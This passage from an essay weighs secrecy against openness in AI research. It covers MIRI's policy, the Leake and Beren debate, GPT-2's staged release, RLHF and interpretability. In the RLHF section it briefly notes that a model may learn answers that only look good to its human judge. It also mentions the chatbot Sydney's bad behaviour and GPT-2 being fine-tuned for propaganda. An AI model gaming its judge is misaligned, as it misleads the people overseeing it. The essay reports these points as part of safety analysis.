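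Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained the risk of publishing such work with two examples from mathematics. One is interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors in a computer's calculations by returning a lower and an upper bound for each operation instead of a single number. If a number lies between 4 and 9, for instance, its square root lies between 2 and 3. The method makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, it should spread them as widely as possible, because other developers could use them to make their systems safer without making them more capable.

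Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning. Yet it cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. A similar insight might look harmless when it appeared and contribute to much more capable AI years later.

MIRI did not know which kind of insight it would find and thought nobody could easily tell in advance, so it preferred to delay publication, possibly for a very long time. Soares acknowledged that this reason is weaker if AGI is close. A new foundational theory would then have little time to influence capabilities, and it would be useful mainly for making existing methods safer. Yudkowsky's argument about leaked code does not weaken in the same way, because somebody could misuse a finished system without further years of theory.

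Soares also claimed that secrecy helped people think. Researchers who knew that a discovery might be dangerous tended to avoid ideas they had not yet checked for possible effects on capabilities. Under the policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and judge its dangers only before wider release. At MIRI retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private, participants reported that they could think more freely and brainstorm further.

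Those reports are weak evidence that secrecy was the cause. MIRI did not compare matched groups, and a retreat also removes people from their usual distractions. During the pandemic, many of its researchers moved to quiet rural places in small groups, and MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that research there felt faster. The earlier retreats may have helped for the same reason.

Several of MIRI's other reasons had little to do with danger. It wanted to spend its time doing research instead of explaining it, and it thought its unfinished ideas were of little use to outsiders. Soares compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which recorded his many discoveries about electricity and magnetism over hundreds of pages. Most scientists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to condense those discoveries into a few equations. These reasons justify delaying publication even of harmless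 work, but only while the work is hard to use, when an unsafe developer would also get little from it.

MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would have more trouble recruiting and assessing researchers, receive less outside criticism, and have less to show donors. Its work would also do less to help other safety researchers. The longer it held an idea back, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they would be to waste effort rediscovering it.

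### What became of the programme

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. The work had moved too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some researchers left MIRI, some tried to rescue the programme, and others turned to different experiments.

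Soares did not know whether the programme failed because of its execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He did not blame secrecy, and the failure does not prove that secrecy was the cause, since much ambitious research fails in public too. But outsiders who had seen the work might have found a flaw in the theory earlier. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the work would have helped anyone build more capable AI, so the data Clark hoped for amounted to little more than one unsuccessful programme with no public equivalent to compare it with.

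MIRI also became more open in some ways after this. In 2022, in the discussion under Yudkowsky's document, Bensinger said he wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches to alignment. He advised anyone with a promising new idea to start by posting it on LessWrong, a public forum. He thought good outcomes were now more likely if the wider community talked more candidly. MIRI's leaders also no longer had a research direction of their own that deserved most of their time, which weakened the case for working in a closed group.

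MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced a larger change, making public communication and policy the institute's top priority while still supporting some technical research. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

The case for a halt follows fairly naturally from the lead-time argument. If alignment needs much longer than any project's lead, one closed project cannot finish safely, however well it guards its code. A halt would provide the extra time by stopping the competitors as well. But to call for one, MIRI had to persuade governments and the public that AI might soon become extremely powerful, and some supporters of secrecy think people should hear less about that.

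### Leake's rule against sharing

Leake (2024) goes further than Yudkowsky in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*. Tamsin Leake, head of research at Orthogonal, a small alignment research group, argues that almost any idea about AI could do harm if it spread beyond trusted alignment researchers. Yudkowsky's document advises a project that might build AGI, whereas Leake's post addresses every researcher who might share an idea on a forum or in a paper, including people who work only on safety.

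The argument is that building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building just any superintelligence, and that far more people, with far more money and equipment, are working on the easier problem. More people are therefore likely to use a published idea to advance capability than to advance alignment. Even a design meant to be safe might become dangerous with only a few changes, so little research helps only alignment.

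Leake concludes that researchers should ask whether an idea helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, rather than simply whether it helps alignment. Suppose capabilities researchers are on course to build AGI in ten years, and alignment researchers would need twelve to make it safe. An idea that saves the alignment researchers three months but brings AGI forward by six would help alignment but make the situation worse, because AGI would arrive 27 months before it could be made safe instead of 24.

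The larger number of capabilities researchers does not show which field gains more from a published idea. A large field may already know an idea that is new to a small one, or may gain less from it relative to its other work. Leake expects capabilities research to gain more, arguing that alignment researchers tend to think more clearly and so need fewer outside ideas. This is the least convincing part of the argument, and Leake gives no measurements for it. Other researchers have also disputed how often ideas from safety work are good enough to speed up capabilities.

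Leake applies the rule of secrecy even to ideas that are already public, because drawing attention to them can increase the danger, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Leake argues that labeling a method as dangerous doesn't help, because readers will infer that the method is powerful. Leake also doesn't accept a small effect as an excuse for publishing, because it is still an effect in the wrong direction.

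Leake knows of no infrastructure through which alignment researchers could share ideas privately, and suggests that they keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime. Leake admits that this would make alignment harder, but argues that alignment needs more time than capabilities because more of its steps have to follow one another, so slower progress in both fields is better than faster progress in both. However, the rule directly slows the alignment researchers who follow it, while it slows capabilities only by withholding the help their ideas would have given. If that help was small, the rule could make things worse by Leake's own standard.

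### When a warning reveals too much

Leake would still publish some things, such as material that teaches people to reason better or persuades capabilities researchers to stop. But a writer who warns that AGI is dangerous usually has to argue that it would be powerful and that somebody could build it soon. A reader may believe both claims and decide to build it first. The first nuclear bomb similarly led other countries to build their own.

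In another comment, Leake tentatively judged that warnings do more harm than good. A single sufficiently capable organisation or state that decides to build powerful AI could be enough to kill everyone, and people frightened by the warning would struggle to stop every such builder. If nobody told the public, most of the people who knew about AI's power would have thought hard about it by themselves, and Leake expects such people to be more careful than average.

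This judgement is hard to reconcile with the announcements by several companies that they are trying to build AGI. Those companies would learn little from a warning that it might be possible. A warning could still attract a government or investor who has not yet taken the technology seriously, but they are also among the people MIRI would need to persuade to get an international halt. In 2024 MIRI accepted that risk because it saw more hope in public agreement than in quiet research.

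### "Someone else will publish it in six months"

The most common objection inside a research group is that secrecy is futile, since another team will soon publish much the same idea. Yudkowsky includes this objection in his description of token closure, where everyone in a group is officially free not to publish. In such a group, somebody always says that a similar idea will appear six months later and treats anyone who disagrees as arrogant, so a researcher who wants to withhold an idea has to claim to be unusually clever.

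Part of his answer is that a good project removes this social penalty, because its members understand that someone who worries about a discovery is neither boasting nor looking for an excuse to avoid writing papers. This would make a secret easier to keep, but it is not evidence that a secret would last longer than six months.

He argued more fully in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* that the time left before AGI arrives is a shared resource, which researchers use up by publishing papers to gain status and higher salaries. In his view, they use up more time and gain more prestige as they go from keeping a result internal to demonstrating it publicly, explaining the method in a paper, releasing the code, and finally releasing the trained model. He reasoned that a project that stays quiet has not used up that time itself, even if another team would eventually publish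 the same thing.

A six-month delay could matter a great deal in the earlier example. If the careful project publishes its key ideas in year 2, its rival has an unsafe AGI in year 2.5. If somebody else publishes them six months later instead, the rival has its AGI in year 3, just as the careful project finishes its safety work. Two six-month delays would give the project half a year to spare, provided the rival needed one idea before it could look for the other. If other teams could work on both ideas at once, the delays would overlap and the project would gain only six months in total.

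Yudkowsky also thought it would be too late to start keeping secrets once a system was obviously about to become AGI. By then almost everything else a competitor needed would already be public, and the competitor might need only three more months of work. Three or four groups might then reach AGI in quick succession, and even if the first three were careful, the next might not be. A project that wants a useful lead at the end must therefore start withholding results years earlier, when it is much less clear which ones matter.

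He also did not think that a company could rely on its staff to keep an idea secret once 150 of them knew it. He wanted DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to let researchers work in small internal groups that shared their results with nobody else, except perhaps DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. These researchers would still receive promotions and high salaries, so they would not have to sacrifice their careers to keep a secret.

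He did not expect even this to be enough. In the best case he could plausibly imagine, he knew of no way to hold back the next competitor for more than a couple of years, and he did not know how anyone would align an AGI in that time. He still wanted projects to be able to keep secrets, because even if somebody found a way, the work would take time.

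## The case for open publication

Some researchers who take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously still want alignment researchers to publish. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, Beren (2023) says he joined the field believing that people should keep dangerous ideas secret, but changed his mind after seeing how this worked in practice. He still wouldn't share a new technique that made training 100 times faster. But he thinks researchers should call an idea an information hazard only if it is new to the field, has no use in safety, and is backed by strong experimental evidence that it works in large systems and improves capabilities by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

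Few ideas would pass all these tests, so Beren would publish nearly everything. Leake would publish almost nothing.

### Safety research has more to lose

Beren compares capabilities and alignment research to markets. Capabilities researchers are more numerous, share their work freely and get quick feedback from experiments, so they soon learn which ideas are good. Alignment is a smaller field with weaker feedback. If alignment researchers hide their results from one another, they slow their own progress without slowing capabilities research.

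Supporters of secrecy often suggest that a group of trusted experts share everything only among themselves. Beren expects such a group to spend much of its time judging which ideas are dangerous, and to exclude most of the people who will eventually make the important discoveries. He asks what would have happened if only the experts of 2012 had learned about later advances in machine learning. Most of the people who have since advanced the field had not yet joined it in 2012, the year the image-recognition network AlexNet started the deep learning boom.

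Newcomers to alignment research have felt this problem too. After MIRI closed its research in 2018, someone planning a dissertation on related questions wrote online that it would be frustrating to duplicate the institute's insights.

In the discussion under Leake's post, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a rough estimate of the stakes. He assumed that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and that both groups are equally able. On those assumptions, capabilities progress would speed up by less than 10% even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities. If ending publication halved the speed of safety research, the loss would be far greater than that speedup.

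Suppose again that AGI is ten years away and alignment twelve. In Greenblatt's worst case, publication brings AGI forward to just over nine years, nearly three years before anyone can make it safe. If secrecy halves the speed of safety research, AGI still takes ten years but alignment takes 24, which leaves a gap of 14 years. Secrecy would leave a smaller gap than publication only if it slowed safety research by less than about 7%.

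The halving is only an assumption, and counting researchers can mislead if one safety idea turns out to be unusually useful. Another participant cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped OpenAI turn its text predictors into a popular product. Greenblatt doubted that this example showed much. He thought it plausible that people worried about safety had brought AGI closer, but mainly by working on capabilities directly.

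Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) offers a better reply. Bostrom expects safety researchers to be fairly open in any case, so he thinks more openness across all of AI would help capabilities research more than safety research. This is a good objection to a general rule of openness, but a weaker one to Beren, who wants alignment researchers to stay as open as they already are. Both could be right if safety researchers published their work and capabilities researchers did not.

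### Most ideas are worth little until someone tests them

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, told Leake that it is very hard to come up with an idea that greatly helps capabilities, even for people who try. Someone who finds one must persuade other researchers, who are busy promoting their own theories of how to reach AGI. These researchers have seen so many ideas that they ignore new ones without strong experimental evidence or the support of a highly respected colleague. Gao thinks the valuable thing is knowing which ideas are correct.

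He was defending alignment researchers who might accidentally reveal something useful. He thought those who work directly on capabilities should stop.

Another participant supported Gao with examples from the history of deep learning. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, and Adam, a popular training method, both succeeded, though arguably not for the reasons their inventors gave. Many clever ideas about Bayesian neural networks, which treat their weights as uncertain, turned out to be almost useless. Researchers could not have told which of these ideas would be useful just by reading about them.

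Similarly, Beren reports that people have often told him in private that they had a very dangerous idea. When they explained it, he recognised something that had been in the literature for years with mixed results. He adds that researchers can rarely publish failed experiments, so an apparent gap in the literature may be an idea that several doctoral students have already tried and abandoned.

Those conversations may be too reassuring, since Beren could judge only the ideas people were willing to tell him. Anyone with a truly dangerous idea may have kept quiet.

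The best reply to Gao is that a few ideas may matter far more than all the others, in which case it is little reassurance that the average idea is worthless. In a discussion of Beren's post, one critic argued that whole fields grow out of compact insights, such as Claude Shannon's theory of information, and that most later work applies them.

Suppose alignment researchers publish 1,000 untested ideas, one of which would save AGI developers two years. If a test costs $100,000, a laboratory might have to spend $100 million to find the good one, and it would probably prefer to test its own ideas. If a test costs $1,000, the search costs at most $1 million and is well worth doing. So Gao's argument is strong while experiments are expensive, and weakens as they get cheaper.

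The effect of publishing also depends on who publishes. A famous researcher can draw attention to an idea that others would have ignored, and a laboratory that publishes proof that a method works in a large model gives away what Gao considers scarce.

### How secrecy distorts judgement

According to Beren, people gain status by claiming to have a dangerous secret, because they appear brilliant and responsible. Nobody can show that the idea is bad without seeing it, so the claim carries little risk. The person making it may be sincere. Someone who doesn't intend to use an idea has little reason to spend days checking whether it is new, so they never learn that it is old or wrong. After this has happened a few times, dangerous ideas seem easy to find.

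Secrecy can also protect bad decisions, because leaders can claim to have good reasons that are too dangerous to share. Beren warns that a cynical leader could use the same excuse to isolate employees or threaten whistleblowers. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* describes information hazards as a major obstacle to good judgement in the effective altruism movement's work to prevent biological catastrophes.

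Beren relies on his own observations, and MIRI's researchers reported nearly the opposite, that privacy helped them think. The two accounts are compatible, because a private group may think well if its members criticise one another freely, while a researcher who tells nobody gets no criticism.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks even a large company's internal criticism is often too weak. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with a Google executive, he describes ideas that looked better as they rose through a company's hierarchy because nobody had challenged or verified them. He doesn't count unpublished work as research, "because you can fool yourself".

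Developers may fool themselves most easily about safety because, as Bostrom points out, they get more objective feedback about what a system can do than about whether it is safe. An unsafe system may perform well right up to an accident, while a weak one fails its tests. Outside criticism should therefore improve safety work more than capabilities work. Bostrom suggests a parallel with the bird flu dispute, in which the researchers who made the viruses were more confident about the experiments than epidemiologists in a neighbouring field were.

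He also thinks outsiders may care more about safety, because they have less to gain from a better product. An exceptionally conscientious project might instead attract less careful contributors if it opened up. But he warns that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally conscientious, whether or not they are.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what their staff could publish around 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former employee described OpenAI's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Some of the caution was commercial, since a paper could help a competitor or alarm the public. When a company withholds a paper, outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding a dangerous method, a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

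But a company can accept scrutiny without publishing, for instance by letting selected experts inspect its systems under a confidentiality agreement. Bostrom favours partial openness of this kind, in which outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans without learning too many sensitive details. This would address much of the concern about unchecked safety claims, provided the company could not choose lenient inspectors. It would help the wider alignment field less, because other researchers still could not build on the company's findings.

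### Who would hold the power

Keeping an AI advance secret gives those who hold it power over everyone else, even if they are careful with it. Yudkowsky's plan requires such power, because the first safe project would have to stop all the others. In *Clopen AI*, an article on which parts of AI research should be open, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and decide its values. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for co-founding OpenAI. In a 2015 interview that Bostrom quotes, he said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group had a monopoly.

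LeCun makes this argument more forcefully than almost anyone. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called concentrated power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". He repeated the warning in a 2026 keynote at the United Nations (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He said that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants, all of which are biased in some way, and that if a handful of American and Chinese companies control them all, those companies' biases will threaten democracy and cultural diversity. He wants people to have a wide choice of assistants for the same reason that they need a varied press.

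He rejects the premise that AI is too dangerous to share. Some people fear that open systems would help criminals carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but he told the audience that "those dangers are very widely overstated". He compared restricting AI to trying to limit the printing press in the 15th century, and called this "medieval obscurantism".

LeCun is confident mainly because he thinks today's language models mostly store and repeat knowledge. He makes an exception for mathematics and coding, where he thinks they can invent a little because a computer can check their answers. That exception weakens his reassurance about cyberattacks, which depend heavily on coding. The printing press comparison is also imperfect, since a book can explain how to break into a computer but cannot do it for the reader. His warning about power doesn't depend on these points, though a person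 could accept it and still fear an accident with AGI.

Bostrom agrees that openness makes a monopoly by one developer less likely, and considers this attractive. But he doesn't think openness necessarily spreads power widely. If everyone has the same algorithms, whoever owns the most computers has an advantage, which favours the people and governments that are already rich and powerful.

If computers are plentiful and only a few ideas are missing, openness helps small groups instead. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he admits is too simple to be realistic. In the model, building AI requires several key ideas, and each year of a researcher's work gives the same chance of finding any one of them. If a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding a given idea in time, a team of ten has a chance of 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%.

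| Ideas still to find | Lone researcher succeeds | Team of ten succeeds | Team's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.1% | 28% | about 276 times |
| One, after others publish two | 10% | 65% | 6.5 times |

Publication raises the chances that either a large company or a lone researcher will complete the decisive system, but it helps the lone researcher far more. People who distrust large companies may welcome this, but it also means that a single person or a tiny company could complete the system and hold the monopoly that openness was supposed to prevent.

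Bostrom is also sceptical that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw, and those systems could all fail together. If a future weapon is much easier to use than to defend against, a world with many independent developers is more likely to contain one who uses it. He thinks it may be easier to agree on global rules when fewer people have advanced AI.

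### Papers, code and weights

These arguments support different kinds of release. Beren and Gao focus on criticism and the exchange of ideas. For these, researchers need a clear description of a method and sometimes the code to test it, but seldom the weights of the most capable model.

LeCun defends all three, but says in *Learning Abstractions* that publication is most useful for basic research and matters less as work approaches a product, when a company may want to protect its advantage. He attributes much of the speed of progress in AI to free programming tools such as PyTorch and the habit of publishing code. He accepts that someone could set a higher bar for publication on grounds of safety or geopolitics, but warns that "the more secretive you become, the more you slow yourself down."

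Someone who fears AGI would see a slowdown as a reason for secrecy. LeCun also says that no small team working in secret will solve the scientific problems that remain before human-level AI. If he is right, Yudkowsky's careful project would never reach AGI by itself, but every published breakthrough would bring AGI closer for everyone. People who agree with LeCun about how science works can therefore still disagree about publication, depending on whether they want AGI soon.

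The argument about power requires open weights, or something close to them, because a paper on training methods is of little use to a country that can't afford the training run. LeCun told the United Nations audience about Project Tapestry, in which partners would jointly train a large model. Each partner would keep its own data and share only the model's parameters. Anyone could then adapt the finished model to their own language and culture.

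The AI researcher Joelle Pineau also defends open weights on safety grounds. In Amii's *Why Every AI Lab Must Open Its Doors*, an article about a podcast interview, she argues that they let the research community find flaws and reduce risks that would stay hidden in a closed model. She also worries that closed models will lead to an "algorithmic monoculture". But open models may lead to one too if most developers adapt the same model, so Bostrom's warning about shared flaws also applies to them.

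A release of weights is also the hardest to correct, because the weights are ready to use and the developer cannot recall the copies. A researcher could therefore reasonably publish papers freely and still oppose releasing a powerful model's weights.

### Open early, closed later

Bostrom's conclusions also depend on the time frame. He expects more openness about science and code to do modest good in the short run, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. Over a somewhat longer period, a developer that voluntarily shares its basic research would probably speed up progress. A law or custom that required every company to share might not, because companies might invest less in research if they could no longer profit from exclusive ideas.

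In the long run, he worries more about a closer race than about the extra speed. If competitors shared algorithms and code, they would differ only in computing power and data. If making a finished AI safe took another six months, or made it run 100 times slower, only a developer with a large lead could accept the delay or handicap. Much the same concern led Yudkowsky to recommend secrecy.

How much this matters depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want advanced AI as soon as possible, since it might greatly extend life. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a catastrophe that would prevent them from existing.

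Bostrom sees a possible compromise in which a project is open at first and closes later. If advanced AI is still far away, most of what researchers publish today would have spread by the final stage anyway. This compromise becomes less attractive as advanced AI gets nearer. It also weakens the argument from power, because people have little reason to trust a company's promise to share the benefits if it can stop sharing at the critical moment. Closing an open project may also be harder than opening a closed one.

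He has fewer doubts about safety techniques, which he thinks developers should share as long as doing so doesn't reveal too much else. Leake thinks that condition would exclude almost everything.

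## The case for deciding result by result

In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe set out what a researcher should weigh before releasing work that others might misuse. They think neither secrecy nor openness can suit every result, because a publication that mostly helps defenders in one field may mostly help attackers in another.

### Who gains from a publication

A published result can help people cause harm, and it can also help people prevent that harm. Shevlane and Dafoe compare the two effects by asking these questions:

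| Factor | About attackers | About defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession (having the knowledge even if nobody publishes it) | Would they discover it themselves, or get it from one another? | Would they find the insight themselves? Do they already know about the problem? |
| Capacity to absorb and apply it | Would they read and understand it? Does it contain everything they need? Can they turn defensive knowledge into an attack? | The same questions, including whether they can turn knowledge of an attack into a defence |
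| Resources for finding a solution | – | How many more people would work on one? |
| Availability of effective solutions | – | Is the weakness superficial or fundamental? Can they detect an attack, and is that enough to stop or deter it? Could an attack overwhelm any defence? |
| Difficulty of spreading the solution | – | Can one organisation impose it centrally? If not, how readily would people adopt it? |

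For software flaws, most of the answers favour publication. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, since finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. So there is a reasonable case for publishing a flaw once the vendor has had time to fix it.

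Other fields have nothing like a software patch. In 2003 a researcher described how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete defence was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against, so knowing how to make one helps defenders less. Airports and oil facilities have no cheap protection against drones, which can approach along many paths. In the 1960s, a published centrifuge design would have helped India and Pakistan build nuclear bombs, but it would not have helped either country build better bunkers.

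Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like these cases than like a software flaw. AI can imitate people, so attackers may exploit an ordinary social habit. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. People rely on voices to tell who is speaking, and nobody can patch that habit. A detector might catch fake voices, but somebody would have to monitor calls and put up with false alarms, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

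They also expect large technology companies to run many of the defences. Those companies employ enough AI researchers to discover a good deal themselves, so they gain less from a publication than a poorly equipped attacker does. The tentative conclusion is that publishing AI research with a risk of misuse makes people less secure in a significant fraction of cases. This conclusion rests on comparisons between fields, not on a count of actual attacks. It also depends on the target. When someone uses AI to find flaws in software, vendors can still patch them, so the usual reasons for disclosure apply.

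A result that reduces security may still be worth publishing, because publication also helps science and the economy and lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing. A researcher could reasonably publish something that helps attackers slightly and everybody else a lot.

The framework is mainly about deliberate misuse, but an appendix extends it to accidents by replacing attackers with careless users. The main difference is that researchers can fix the technology itself. A group with a powerful but unreliable method could hold it back until they had made it reliable. If the method would give a careless developer most of what AGI requires, the fix would be a solution to alignment, and the framework leads to much the same advice as Yudkowsky's.

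Shevlane and Dafoe also agree with him that researchers shouldn't decide to publish because another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten groups each publish because the other nine might, they can release a result that all ten would have preferred to hold back. But a group that follows this rule alone may give up the benefits of publishing without keeping the result secret for long.

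### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a passage for several paragraphs, though it took a few tries to get a good sample and the model sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

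The company released a technical paper and a version of the model about 8% of the full size. It withheld the larger versions' weights, the training data and the training code. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model from the paper. It hoped that few would do so at first and that others would use the time to discuss what to do. Withholding the weights mainly affected people who could not train such a model themselves.

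The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the model because researchers have to consider how people will misuse what they release. The digital rights group EFF took no position on the decision, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. In the meantime, it shared the unreleased versions with outside research groups and asked them to look for problems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, Cornell researchers found that 72% of people in one group judged the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of GPT-2's samples, as a propagandist might. Another partner showed that extremists could fine-tune the model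 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

Detection turned out to be difficult. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. If 100 out of 10,000 posts were synthetic, a detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of human posts would flag 95 synthetic posts and 495 human ones, so about five out of six flags would be false.

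When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Smaller versions had been public for months by then, so this is some evidence that fears of misuse were exaggerated. But OpenAI admitted that it could not know about every threat, and the public did not have the full-size version for the first six months.

The method spread despite the delay. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large. No one had yet released a full-size copy to the public. The start-up Hugging Face and the makers of Grover, a similar model that writes fake news, had also withheld their larger models. An independent researcher, Connor Leahy, had announced plans to publish his own replication in defiance of OpenAI's policy, according to CSET, a research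 centre at Georgetown University. The two Brown University students then published a replication before OpenAI released the original.

OpenAI judged both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review's account of the company's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The partnerships produced measurements that would otherwise have come after release, if at all. On a ten-point scale, readers gave the medium version's text a credibility score of 6.07, the next version's 6.72 and the full model's 6.91. The small last increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. This shows a weakness of staged release, because a developer who compares each version only with the previous one can approve many small changes without ever deciding whether their combined effect is acceptable.

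The worry about GPT-2 looks premature because the model is very weak by today's standards, but it makes more sense as a worry about the models that followed. Critics had objected that GPT-2's text was too hard to control for a disinformation campaign, but within months the models Grover and CTRL could write text to fit a given headline. Shevlane and Dafoe use this example to argue that researchers should judge the family of methods a paper belongs to, because one model's weaknesses may soon disappear.

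### Training on human feedback

The misuses of a text generator were fairly easy to list, but a safety technique can do harm less directly, by making AI more useful and so drawing money into capabilities research. Critics say this happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in 2023, soon after the technique had helped to produce ChatGPT.

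He thinks researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have working solutions to the easy ones. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. Once someone had shown that it worked, others could study how it fails, for instance when a model learns to give answers that only look good to the person judging them. More ambitious proposals need the same components. In one, called debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

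Christiano considers the harm small. He thought companies would have developed the technique anyway when they needed it, and that simply training a model on examples of good answers worked nearly as well at the time. He also doubts that it helps to delay AI by leaving it less useful, because people would underestimate what the systems could do and progress would speed up abruptly when they noticed. His "wild guess" was that all his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, including some on early language models, had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

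Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, thought this estimate was far too low. He believed that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, and that RLHF accounted for most of its success. Christiano gave more credit to OpenAI's decisions to train ChatGPT to talk directly with users and make it much easier to try, and to the fact that most people had not yet noticed how far language models had come.

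Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that, overall, AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building AGI. He also worried that large and less careful companies had joined the race, an effect neither estimate captures well.

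The evidence on how much RLHF itself contributed was poor, and nobody had two models that differed only in whether they used it. Christiano cited comparisons in which an OpenAI model trained with RLHF did only modestly better than one trained without it. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which he believed was trained without RLHF and considered commercially useless because it behaved so badly. But he based that belief on another commentator's guesses, and others in the discussion blamed Sydney's behavior on poor training data.

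Another critic argued that if others would have developed the technique anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it accelerated capabilities. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right that the critic's argument is too simple, but an earlier start also gives companies more time to profit from the technique. The objection he found most compelling was that he could have waited and worked on something else, because much of the safety research he had hoped to build on RLHF needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected.

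RLHF is now a standard method. This fits Christiano's prediction that companies would adopt it whatever safety researchers did, but it would also have happened if his critics were right, and nobody can test what would have happened without his work. The method has not solved alignment, and Christiano never expected a simple version of it to.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model to try to explain why it gives a particular answer. Most people in AI safety consider this useful. Nate Soares does too, but in 2023 he warned that researchers might not always be able to publish all of it.

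In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares argues that people who understand how a model works may also see how to make it more capable. He guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected that researchers who got far enough to make AI much safer would find serious capability improvements first, and would have to close their work before then. He wanted them to share results freely within a network of people from different organisations who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities. His proposal is more permissive than MIRI's policy for its own research. He also thought that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with direct capabilities work.

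Some of his readers believed that interpretability had already fed into new model designs. One knew of two recent papers on language models, both from the same laboratory, that had used it in this way. The best-known example was Hyena, a 2023 design for language models. Its paper cites interpretability research, including work by the AI company Anthropic on induction heads, which are parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. The claim therefore has a basis, but a citation doesn't prove that Hyena's designers needed this research, and today's language models are still based on the transformer. Another reader thought interpretability had no record of leading to improvements of any kind.

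That may change as models grow. Developers have found many improvements by trying small modifications, but this gets expensive when each trial needs a large model, so they may turn to theory instead. Some companies already have commercial hopes for the field. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* describes the company's ambition to move from unreliable AI to "intentionally designed systems". A developer who could design a model's internals would probably use that skill to improve its performance as well as its safety.

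One reader of Soares's post argued that secrecy would also have greater drawbacks here than the post suggests, because interpretability tools, like cars and programming libraries, become good when thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes. He would accept AI being six months more advanced in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much people would learn by looking and whether they would act on it.

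### The unilateralist's curse

In all three cases, researchers disagreed about whether work was too dangerous to release. When several researchers can each release the same work, the one who worries least decides whether it comes out. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this problem, which is the main objection to letting researchers decide result by result.

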